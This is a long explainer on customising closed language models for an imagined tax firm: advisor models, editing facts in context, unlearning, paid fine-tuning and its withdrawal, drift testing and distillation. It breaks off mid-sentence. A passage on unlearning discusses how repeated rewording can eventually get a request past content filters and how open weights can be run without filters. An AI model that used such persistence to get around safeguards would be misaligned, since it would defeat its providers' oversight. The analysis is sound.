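Advice from an untrained model often hurts performance, as in the fall from 64.8% to 52.0% on the tax task. On the larger tests by Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, an untrained 8-billion-weight advisor lowered all four average scores, though by at most about two points on BFCL-v3. An untrained frontier model used as the advisor raised all four.

However, even a strong advisor can lower accuracy. Polezhaev and colleagues tested Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on 200 questions that require combining facts from several passages. It answered 38.6% correctly alone, 30.2% when it could consult another instance of itself, and 51.0% with a trained 4-billion-weight advisor. Their training method compares 16 pieces of advice from the same point in an unfinished attempt, so the reward reflects what the advice changed. In use, the agent could ask for help up to three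 times and usually asked once, whereas the frontier models in the earlier work rarely asked.

Advice that helps one model can hurt another. On difficult web-search questions, the small model tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from suggestions to search further. A larger model tended to keep searching after it had the answer and gained most from being told to stop. One trained advisor slightly helped the small model but lowered the larger model's score from 48.8% to 44.5%.

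The prompt writers also transferred unevenly to other models. Singhal and colleagues found that theirs raised the score of a larger model from the family it trained with by 12.3 points, but on average lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 nano by 2.7 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.7. Sayana and colleagues trained theirs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and gained 28 points on a bracket-matching task, but the same prompts gained only 5 points on a weaker Gemini model and 7.5 on a stronger one. The tax firm should therefore include a run without the advisor when it reruns its test cases after changing models.

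### Do the gains shrink as large models improve?

An advisor's benefit shrinks when the large model acquires the knowledge that the advisor was supplying. The Kalamang advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but GPT-5's by only 1.6, since GPT-5 was already close to the human expert's 51.6. The software advisor saved Gemini 3 Pro 5.4 steps but saved only one for GPT-5, which needed just 8.1 without it. An advisor trained on ordinary competition mathematics gave GPT-4o mini no significant improvement, because it supplied nothing the model didn't already know.

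In the tax results, by contrast, the stronger model gained more, with 18.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 12.0 for GPT-4.1 mini. The test had only 25 questions, so this is weak evidence that better models make better use of advice. The stronger students in these tests also received advice fitted to a weaker one, which complicates the comparison. Advisors trained directly with strong systems, as in AdviSD and the financial agent, still produced gains of between 3.7 and 10 points.

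House style is a safer subject for the tax firm's advisor than tax law. A better large model may learn the law from public sources, but it will not learn how the partners like their letters unless somebody tells it.

### What "no forgetting" means here

An advisor doesn't change the large model's weights, so it avoids the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause, but irrelevant advice could still worsen the model's answers to other questions. Asawa and colleagues report no such effect. Advisors trained on review length and on styles of mathematical explanation left GPT-4o mini's accuracy essentially unchanged on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini with the review-length advisor also showed no loss in mathematics, Kalamang translation or predicting code output. But advice about the length of a review is easy to ignore when the question is about algebra, and the explanation advisor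 had trained on problems from MATH-500 itself.

Agrawal, Cui and colleagues ran a harder test, moving advisors trained on BFCL-v3 to four other tool-use benchmarks, where the advice was close enough to the task to mislead. The advisor trained on reward alone raised the average slightly but lowered some scores. On one benchmark, for example, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the right tool 70.0% of the time with the advisor and 71.9% without it, with little variation between training runs. Models with AdviSD advisors did better than unaided models on nearly every measure, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on one set of multi-step tasks fell from 86.7% to 85.0%, well within the variation between runs. The firm can avoid the problem by calling the advisor only for client letters and sending other work straight to the large model.

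## Can a fact be corrected without touching the weights?

Knowledge editing means changing what a model says about a particular fact while leaving its other answers alone. The tax firm needs this for the ceiling on one deduction, which has dropped from 5,000 to 3,000. A successful edit passes three tests:

- When a client asks for the ceiling, the model answers 3,000.
- Rephrased questions, and questions whose answers depend on the ceiling, get answers that follow from 3,000.
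- Unrelated answers stay the same. A different deduction that really does have a ceiling of 5,000 keeps it.

*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these tests reliability, generality and specificity. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats consequences as a separate test, called portability.

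Weight-editing methods either find the weights that seem to hold a fact and change them, or train a second network to calculate the change. A customer of a closed model can use neither, because both require reading and overwriting the weights.

### Putting the new fact in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to add a sentence to the request, such as "The ceiling on this deduction is 3,000". In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a model may apply the new fact too widely. They tested GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights, on CounterFact, a collection of invented changes to facts. With only the new fact in the prompt, the model favoured the new answer on 99.7% of direct questions and 91.0% of rephrased ones, but it kept the correct answer on only 37.9% of unrelated questions. The unrelated questions were deliberately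 hard, since the correct answer to each was the edited fact's original answer, as with the firm's other deduction.

IKE (in-context knowledge editing) puts 32 worked examples before the edit. Each example contains a new fact, a question and an answer. "Copy" examples repeat the new fact, "update" examples use it to answer a rephrased question, and "retain" examples ask about something else and give the original answer. A program picks the examples most similar to the edit. IKE raised the score on unrelated questions to 77.0%, about the same as the best weight-editing method in the comparison. Without the retain examples, the score fell to 11.5%. The largest model tested, OPT-175B, reached 85.1%.

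These scores only record which of two answers the model considered more probable. They don't show what it would have written in a letter.

### Keeping the edits in a separate memory

A prompt has room for only so many edits. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, stores them outside the model and works as follows:

1. The customer saves each edit as text in a memory.
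2. When a question arrives, a small classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to it.
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers, using the question and that edit. Otherwise the large model answers as usual.

On a hard set of questions, with ten edits in the memory, SERAC gave the right new answer 91.3% of the time and changed 2.8% of the answers it should have left alone. For fine-tuning, the figures were 32.1% and 10.9%. Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. On the hardest questions that an edit should have affected, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time, while the second model was right 98.7% of the time when given the correct edit.

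Mitchell and colleagues also tried giving the retrieved edit to the original model instead of a second one. This succeeded only 27.8% of the time, because the original model, which had 770 million weights, often failed to use the text. A separate answering model was therefore worth having in 2022. For the tax firm it would be a drawback, because a small model would write every letter that mentions the deduction.

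### Rewriting the answer afterwards

*Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed postEdit, which corrects the large model's answer without changing the request. A search program on the customer's side finds the stored edit most similar to the question. A local model with 7 billion weights then reads the question, the edit and the answer, and either rewrites the answer or outputs a marker meaning that no change is needed.

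The table compares the methods on ChatGPT, using CounterFact. The first three columns score whether an answer contains the right fact and omits the wrong one. The last column measures how much of the original wording remains, apart from the fact itself.

| Method | Direct questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions | Wording kept on direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 85.2 | 86.7 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
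| IKE | 94.2 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 24.1 |
| SERAC | 95.4 | 87.4 | 96.1 | 35.7 |
| postEdit | 96.8 | 94.7 | 99.4 | 88.7 |

PostEdit has an advantage in the last column because it starts from the original answer. It would still suit the tax firm, which wants to correct a figure without losing its house style. PostEdit also keeps the edits private, whereas IKE sends them to the provider, but the provider still sees the client's question. The comparison did not test the consequences of a corrected fact.

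### Following one rule through a calculation

Suppose a client earns 40,000 and spends 4,500 on something the deduction covers. Tax is 20% of the remaining income, and anyone who owes more than 7,250 must pay in instalments.

| | Ceiling of 5,000 | Ceiling of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deducted | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Taxable income | 35,500 | 37,000 |
| Tax | 7,100 | 7,400 |
| Instalments | No | Yes |

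The new ceiling changes every line, including the advice at the end. A letter based on the old rule might never mention 5,000, so a filter that searches for that number would miss it. PostEdit would have to infer from an edit about a ceiling that three figures must change and the conclusion must be reversed.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE* to test consequences like these. One question asks who is married to the British prime minister after an edit has changed the prime minister. Before editing, GPT-J, reasoning step by step, answered 39.5% of the invented multi-step questions correctly. After the weight-editing method MEMIT had changed the facts, GPT-J could repeat 96.2% of them but answered only 11.8% of the multi-step questions correctly. Facts added by fine-tuning have a similar weakness. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuned models correctly answered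 only about 30% of questions in which the new fact was an intermediate step.

Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, keeps the edits in a memory and has the large model break the question into parts. For the tax client, it might run like this:

1. The model asks itself what the ceiling is and answers 5,000 from memory.
2. A search program finds the stored edit closest to that sub-question, which gives the ceiling as 3,000.
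3. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer. It does, so the model switches to 3,000.
4. The model moves on to the amount deducted, then the tax, then the instalments, and checks each answer against the memory in the same way.

On questions about invented changes, GPT-J with MeLLo scored 38.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 52.1%, but GPT-3.5 fell to 30.9% when the memory held the edits for 3,000 cases at once. On real changes, such as new heads of government, GPT-3.5 scored 91.1% for single cases and 85.5% with all 1,868 cases in the memory. The questions about real changes involved only one edit each, while those about invented changes involved up to four. If a search finds each edit 90% of the time, independently, it finds all four only 66% of the time. The scoring was lenient, because a case counted as correct if the model got any one of three wordings right.

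### What newer tests show

In *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose IKE's examples. They reported up to 17.1% more successful edits, with no loss of accuracy on unrelated questions. A year later, Wang and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, did find a loss. On Llama-3.2-3B, the trained selector raised success on direct questions from IKE's 78.0% to 85.0%, but the share of unrelated facts that stayed intact fell from 52.0% to 34.7%. Training rewarded only successful edits, so the selector learned to discard the retain examples.

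Wang and colleagues added penalties for missing a rephrased question and for changing an unrelated answer. Their version reached 92.0% on direct questions and 57.7% on unrelated ones. On another dataset, no method preserved more than 22% of the unrelated facts. All of these models were small. IKE's earlier results suggest that larger models do better, but the firm should still include unrelated questions in its tests.

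Ren and colleagues compared weight editing with SCR, a simple system that stores edits as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. They tested both on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, applying many edits in sequence. SCR answered 90% of direct questions about the edits correctly, compared with 46% for the best weight-editing method. Most of the other weight-editing methods fell to zero or near it. SCR did no worse than the unedited model on unrelated questions, though each answer took longer. But it answered only 45% of questions about the edits' consequences correctly, so the model could often state a new fact without applying it.

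If all the firm's rules fit in the prompt, it can skip the search. Earlier comparisons cited in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) found that supplying long documents whole generally gives more accurate answers than retrieving passages, at a much higher cost. For example, 200 rules of 50 tokens each would add 10,000 tokens to every request, while the three most relevant would add 150. A firm that needs retrieval can start with a simple system. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) found that retrieving passages once and presenting them in their original order matched or outperformed two more elaborate systems.

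### When the old fact comes back

A model may still answer from its training after reading a correction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this on five recent models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with a sentence giving a false answer. When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and then saw the sentence, the rates dropped to 85.1% and 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override in this second setting. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence 84.6% of the time for the most obscure facts and 53.8% for the most famous.

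The tax firm should therefore state the new ceiling before the model answers, unlike MeLLo, where the model commits to an answer before it sees the edit. Telling the models to use their own knowledge cut the rate at which they followed the sentence from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model, so an instruction such as "answer from your knowledge of tax law" could undo the edit. The sentences in this experiment were false and the models still readily followed them without that instruction, so a mistake in the firm's documents will probably end up in its letters.

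Edits can also contradict each other. Suppose the firm's folder contains both last year's guidance and this year's, and the search returns both. Jeripity Venkata reviews earlier studies in which models tend to prefer the passage that agrees with their training, which here is the outdated one. Deleting the old guidance would cause errors in late returns for last year, so the firm should label each rule with its tax year and retrieve only the rules for the year in question. Contradictions are easy to miss. Zhong and colleagues had to correct their test set in 2024 because some of its edits conflicted. When nobody knows which source is right, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes giving both answers and attaching a confidence to what the model remembers.

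If the search misses the edit, the model usually has only its old knowledge to go on. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) describes this as a common fault of existing multi-step methods. Suppose the model skips the question about the ceiling and starts with "How much of the 4,500 can the client deduct?" The search may find no match for that wording. The model then answers 4,500, and every later step is consistent with the mistake. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) calls this edit skipping. Retrieving more edits makes a miss less likely but brings in irrelevant ones, which *Reason-KE++* (2025) identifies as a source of errors.

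If only one rule has changed, the firm can skip the search and put that rule in every request about deductions. It can also move the arithmetic into ordinary software, which would apply the new ceiling every time.

### Hiding a fact and removing it

Leaving the old tax rule in the weights does no harm, but some people want information removed. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, give two reasons: the right to be forgotten, under which people can withdraw permission to use their data, and copyright claims.

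One method puts the record to be forgotten into the prompt with a wrong label. Suppose a model trained on credit records has learned to rate Alice "positive". The prompt shows Alice's record with the rating "neutral", then other people's records with their correct ratings, and then the question. The false label lowers the model's confidence in Alice's "positive" rating, ideally to what it would have been if the model had never trained on her record. The correct examples keep the method from lowering that confidence too far and from making other answers worse.

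To check this, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained some models with the record and some without it. They then tested whether the models' errors on that record showed which models had been trained on it. By this measure, their method did as well as weight-based unlearning, and sometimes better. They recommend the method as a patch until the provider can retrain or update the model.

The resemblance lasts only while the prompt is there, and anyone who queries the same model without it gets the original behaviour. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the customer also has to keep the sensitive data to put it in the prompt. Its alternative needs no stored copy afterwards, but it works much like proxy-tuning and so depends on the large model's logits.

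If a former client asks the tax firm to delete their data, the firm can remove it from its own documents, edit memory and logs. If the data were also in the provider's training set, the firm could only block answers about that person in its own product. The client could still get those answers through another company's product built on the same model. Blocking may or may not satisfy the law, but the firm shouldn't tell the client that their data has been removed from the model. *Black-Box Forgetting* (2024), a paper on image models, makes the same distinction between removing the influence of training examples and preventing a model from recognising something.

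A person may object to a company holding their data even if nobody ever sees it. With dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, the harm comes from someone getting the instructions, so a filter that always worked would prevent it. No filter is that reliable, and a user can keep rewording a request. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

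Defenders of suppression can reply that a provider that controls every query doesn't have to allow 1,000 attempts. It can check both requests and answers, update its filters within hours and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Weight-based unlearning isn't a sure alternative either. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that it could not reliably keep knowledge from users who asked for it in different formats, even without access to the weights.

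This reply holds as long as the provider controls every query, which means applying the filters to every product and business customer and keeping the weights from being stolen. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters.

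## What can a customer change by paying the provider to train the model, and how long does it last?

Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and gets back a private version of the model to call through the API. OpenAI launched such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and reported within a year that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. It began to close the service in May 2026.

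### From training file to private model

Suppose the tax firm wants to train its house style into the weights. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets out the procedure on Foundry, a platform that hosts several OpenAI models:

1. The firm prepares a file in which each line holds a client's question and the finished letter. Microsoft accepts as few as ten examples but suggests starting with 50 good ones and working up to hundreds or thousands.
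2. The firm uploads the file, and the service checks its format and size.
3. The firm chooses a base model, a training method and a few settings, such as the number of passes through the file.
4. The service trains for minutes or hours and saves a checkpoint, a working version of the model, after each pass. The last three remain available.
5. The firm deploys one of them and calls it by its own name.

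Providers may also screen the examples for prohibited content and test the trained model. Microsoft, for instance, completes safety evaluations before it releases a checkpoint from a paused job. The firm needs to screen its own examples too, and remove old letters that give the ceiling as 5,000. It must also choose where to train the model. Microsoft's standard tier keeps the data in one region, while the cheaper global tier copies it to wherever there is capacity. That copying may breach the firm's duties to its clients.

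Training on finished letters raises the probability of each token in them. Google sells the same kind of training for its Gemini models, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes. If the partners find it easier to say which of two drafts they prefer, they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Microsoft recommends for style and tone. For a preferred letter A and a rejected letter B, the loss is

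L = −ln σ(β · [ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))])

where p₀ is a letter's probability before training, p is its probability now, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. With β set to 1, doubling A's probability and halving B's makes the bracket ln 4, so σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. A higher β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* covers the equivalent service for Gemini.

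Training on graded answers works much like GRPO. According to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the customer can write the grader as a program or have another model act as judge. A short program could check whether an answer follows the firm's rules on length and on naming the statute first, but checking whether the advice is right would require a judge model or a set of known answers.

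Training itself can be cheap. AWS News Feed (2026) summarises an Amazon example in which tuning a Nova model cost $2.18 and took an hour and a half, and the tuned model cost no more per call than the original. But Microsoft charges for every hour a tuned model is deployed, even if nobody calls it, and deletes a deployment after 15 idle days. The trained model survives, so the customer can deploy it again. A firm that writes most of its letters in one season would have to plan for this.

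### What the customer cannot see

During training, Microsoft shows the customer the loss and the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. Neither is a good measure of whether a letter is right. If the model gets 249 of a letter's 250 tokens right, its token accuracy is 99.6%, but if the wrong token is the ceiling, the client gets bad advice.

Foundry trains by LoRA. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input h by a table of weights W, the tuned model computes

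W · h + B · (A · h)

and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With A and B each 8 numbers wide on their short side, the add-on holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

The firm cannot see any of these tables, so it cannot find out which layers have an add-on, how much training on its letters changed them, or which other behaviour depends on the same layers. It can look for side effects only by testing the model. It can copy checkpoints between its own Microsoft accounts but cannot take them elsewhere, and A and B would be useless without W anyway.

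### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives three dates for the end of self-serve training:

- On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one.
- On July 2, it cut off organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs.

Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this leaves no OpenAI model to retrain on. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 in the first days of January can use the result for little more than a week.

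*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that require training. It also said it would add no models or features to the service before the shutdown.

Developers objected on OpenAI's forum. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money and computing that went into tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted, and noted that OpenAI had only ever let customers train a few models. Another replied that prices for new models were rising. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who tunes GPT-4.1 to play characters wrote that prompts and retrieved documents could not keep a personality consistent.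 A poster in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that the company simply wanted to save money.

OpenAI's reason is plausible for formats and for many styles. Microsoft (2026) raised a support agent's score from 0.60 to 0.92 by changing only its prompt, skills and tools, though Microsoft chose both the agent and the scoring rules. The reason is weaker for a customer who trains a small model to avoid the delay and expense of a large one, because a long prompt adds to both. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, quoted by Sawers, thinks a few companies with dedicated teams train models more than ever, while everyone else works on prompts, tools and tests.

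### Who still sells training

The table lists what providers documented during 2026. The Amazon entries come from AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* and two announcements, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) and *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). Google's model list comes from StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), which summarizes Google's documentation. The open models in that list come from Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

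| Service | Closed models | Open-weight models | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | None | Active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families (examples, mostly also preferences); o4-mini and GPT-5 (graded answers) | Mistral's Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b (examples) | Older GPT models for existing customers only; GPT-5 needs Microsoft's approval |
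| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash (examples); some Gemini models also by preferences or graded answers | Llama 3.1 and others (examples or distillation) | Vary by model |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku (examples); Nova 2 Lite also by graded answers | Llama 3.1 to 3.3 (examples); Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b (graded answers) | Each model in one or two regions |
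| Amazon SageMaker | Not covered by the announcement | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5 72B and others (all three methods) | Vary by model |

The closed models that customers can train are mostly small or old. The only Claude model on Amazon's list, for instance, dates from March 2024. Microsoft does let customers train GPT-5 on graded answers, and moved this option from preview to general release in May, but customers still need approval to use it.

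A new customer has fewer choices than the table shows. Under the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, new customers lost the right to train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini when the base models retired in October, while existing customers keep it until at least April 2027. If Microsoft kept to those dates, the tax firm could now train only GPT-5 (with permission) or an open-weight model.

A customer who pays to train a model may find that the provider doesn't offer training for its successor. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a company running a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Google what to do, because the model was due to shut down in June and Google did not yet offer training for any successor. By mid-June Google had made training available for two smaller Gemini 3 models, but not for a newer Pro model.

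### Training an open-weight model on rented machines

Some services let the customer control the training itself. Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, runs open-weight models with between 4 billion and a trillion weights. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions that the customer's program calls to generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the result. The customer writes the loss, and so could add the penalty against forgetting that Marek and colleagues used.

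This control can improve a model's performance substantially. Thinking Machines Lab reports that ordinary training on examples raised the tool-use accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 42.9% to 63.2%. A method from MIT that has the model learn from its own responses, guided by expert demonstrations, reached 70.6%. Thinking Machines Lab sells training, so it has a commercial interest in saying customers need it, just as OpenAI has an interest in saying they don't.

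Microsoft names Tinker as a way to train weights for Foundry agents. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) also announced a preview of Programmed Training, in which the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the processors.

If the base model is open-weight, the customer may also be able to take the trained model elsewhere. Anyone can download the base, so a customer who has the trained add-on can run the two together on its own machines or with another host. Tinker lets customers download their trained weights. Other platforms may not, even when the base is open-weight, so a customer should check for an export option before paying for training.

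### Retirement dates

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. The notice can be shorter. OpenAI announced the January 14 shutdown on October 14, three months ahead, and gave no reason. It says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running longer.

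A tuned model stops working when the provider shuts down its base model. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI removed tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) identified two misleading statements by the company. In one, left over from 2023, OpenAI said that a retirement would not affect tuned models. In the other, it promised that tuned models would work until it "deprecated" the base model. OpenAI uses that term for the day it announces a shutdown, but the tuned models kept working until the shutdown itself, six months later.

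OpenAI recommended that customers who had tuned GPT-4.1 nano switch to the untuned GPT-5.4 nano. It has since scheduled GPT-5.4 nano to shut down on April 1, 2027, so anyone who switched in October will have to switch again after about five months.

Microsoft retires tuned models in two steps, first ending training and later ending use. Under its June schedule, tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will run until October 14, 2027, nine months longer than at OpenAI. These dates can change. In February, Microsoft (2026) planned to end the use of tuned GPT-4o models in March 2027, but by June it had extended this to October. The lifespans of untuned models may be getting shorter. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 to retire 18 months after its version date, but GPT-5.5 after only 12.

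Customers of other models face the same problem. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* reports that 20 of the 29 models had no suggested replacement. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) lists the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling of the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The price increase could force a customer to leave a model that still works.

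A prompt can disappear too if the customer stores it only with the provider. OpenAI scheduled its saved prompts and its platform for storing and running tests to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move their prompts into their own code. The customer should keep its prompts, test cases and training files on its own machines from the start.

### When the model changes without notice

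Some model names refer to a fixed version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and others to whichever version the provider currently recommends. A customer who uses the undated name can suddenly get a different model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. A dated name removes this risk, but a host can still change the software that runs the model or store the weights less precisely to save money.

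A customer can test for such changes by comparing old answers with new ones. Suppose 80 of 100 letters the firm saved in September open with "Under", but only 65 of 100 new letters for the same requests do. If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the rate would be 72.5%, and the difference between two samples of 100 would have a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. The observed difference of 15 points is 2.4 times that, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

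To compare whole letters, the firm needs a measure k of how similar two texts are. The maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)

Suppose letters from the same month have an average similarity of 0.70 and letters from different months 0.60. The result is then 0.70 + 0.70 − (2 × 0.60) = 0.20. To see whether that is large, the firm shuffles the labels "old" and "new" at random and recalculates the result, say 999 times. If nine shuffles give 0.20 or more, the probability of such a result by chance is about (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%.

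In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this kind of test to compare 31 commercial Llama services against Meta's published weights, and 11 of the services gave measurably different outputs. A closed model has no public weights to compare with, so the firm can only detect a change since its own last sample. If the API returns token probabilities, the firm can also use the signature that Finlayson and colleagues described.

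Frequent testing produces false alarms. With weekly tests at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, so a threshold of 0.1% would be more sensible. Even a real change may not make the letters worse, so after an alarm the firm should rerun its 40 marked cases to check whether the letters still pass.

### What can move to a new model

| Adaptation | What the customer keeps | What a new model requires |
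|---|---|---|
| House rules, tax documents, stored corrections | All of it | A rerun of the test cases |
| Optimised prompt | The text | A test, and a new search if scores drop |
| Small scorer or advisor | Its weights | A test, since gains vary between models |
| Logit bias or proxy-tuning | The numbers or the small models | New work if the vocabulary differs, and an API that still supports the method |
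| Fine-tuning by the provider | The training file, graders and tests | Training from the beginning, if the provider offers it |
| Add-on to an open-weight model | The add-on and its base, which keep working together | Training from the beginning |

Customers cannot move a trained add-on to another model because its numbers are corrections to one particular set of weights. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares it to a private modification of somebody else's software, which takes little to make but must be redone with every release. Customers of a service like OpenAI's therefore had to check their results again after each model retirement, as well as paying for training, and in the end they had no model left to retrain.

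Text is easier to move to a new model, but that model may respond to it differently. OpenAI's replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is GPT-6 Luna, which costs less per token but by default reasons before it answers. Digital Matters warns that this can raise the total cost, slow the answers and break older software that relies on the model to call functions. news.baeke.info (2026) summarises similar guidance from Microsoft, which advises customers to send a small share of real requests to the new model first because tests on saved cases can miss problems. The tax firm might have GPT-6 Luna draft one letter in twenty while GPT-4.1 is still available to write the rest, and have a partner read each GPT-6 Luna draft before it goes out.

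## How much of a closed model can be copied by training on its answers?

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student is usually a smaller model with open weights, and the customer can keep using it after the provider retires the teacher.

### Learning with and without token probabilities

Suppose the teacher would open a certain letter with "Under" 70% of the time and with "Thank" 30% of the time, while the student currently gives them 40% and 60%. If the interface returns token probabilities, the student can learn from both figures at once. The loss for that token is

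L = −Σᵢ pᵢ · ln qᵢ

where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's. Here the loss is 0.79, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

With black-box access, the tax firm sees only a finished letter, say one that opens with "Under". The student then trains as in ordinary fine-tuning, on

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. The first token contributes −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and nothing in the data shows that "Thank" was also acceptable. The firm could recover the 70/30 split only by collecting many answers to the same request. Researchers call this method sequence-level knowledge distillation, but it is simply fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

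A student trained this way tends to drift once it writes its own text, because in training it only predicted the next token of text the teacher wrote. If 1% of its tokens are ones the teacher would never have chosen, 92% of 250-token letters will contain at least one. After the first, the student is continuing a kind of text it never saw in training, so further errors become more likely. The student also sees only good answers, so it never learns which of its own habits to drop, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SODA*.

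One remedy is to have the teacher score each token of the text the student writes, which requires token probabilities. *SWE-OPD* (2026) used this method to train coding agents, which improved even when the teacher scored their attempts only once, before training began. Most closed models don't return these probabilities, so customers need another source of feedback on the student's writing.

### The dispute of 2023

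In March 2023, two cheaply trained models seemed to nearly match the closed models whose answers they had learned from. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built one of them, *Alpaca*, by training Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions and answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Generating the data cost less than $500, and training cost less than $100. In blind comparisons by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The researchers also warned that Alpaca often made things up, such as when it named the wrong capital for Tanzania.

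LMSYS, a group of university researchers, built *Vicuna* (2023) by training LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The training cost about $300. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's total score. The group called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning, areas that GPT-4 did not grade well.

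Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested what such students had learned. They trained LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Then the researchers gave the students Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

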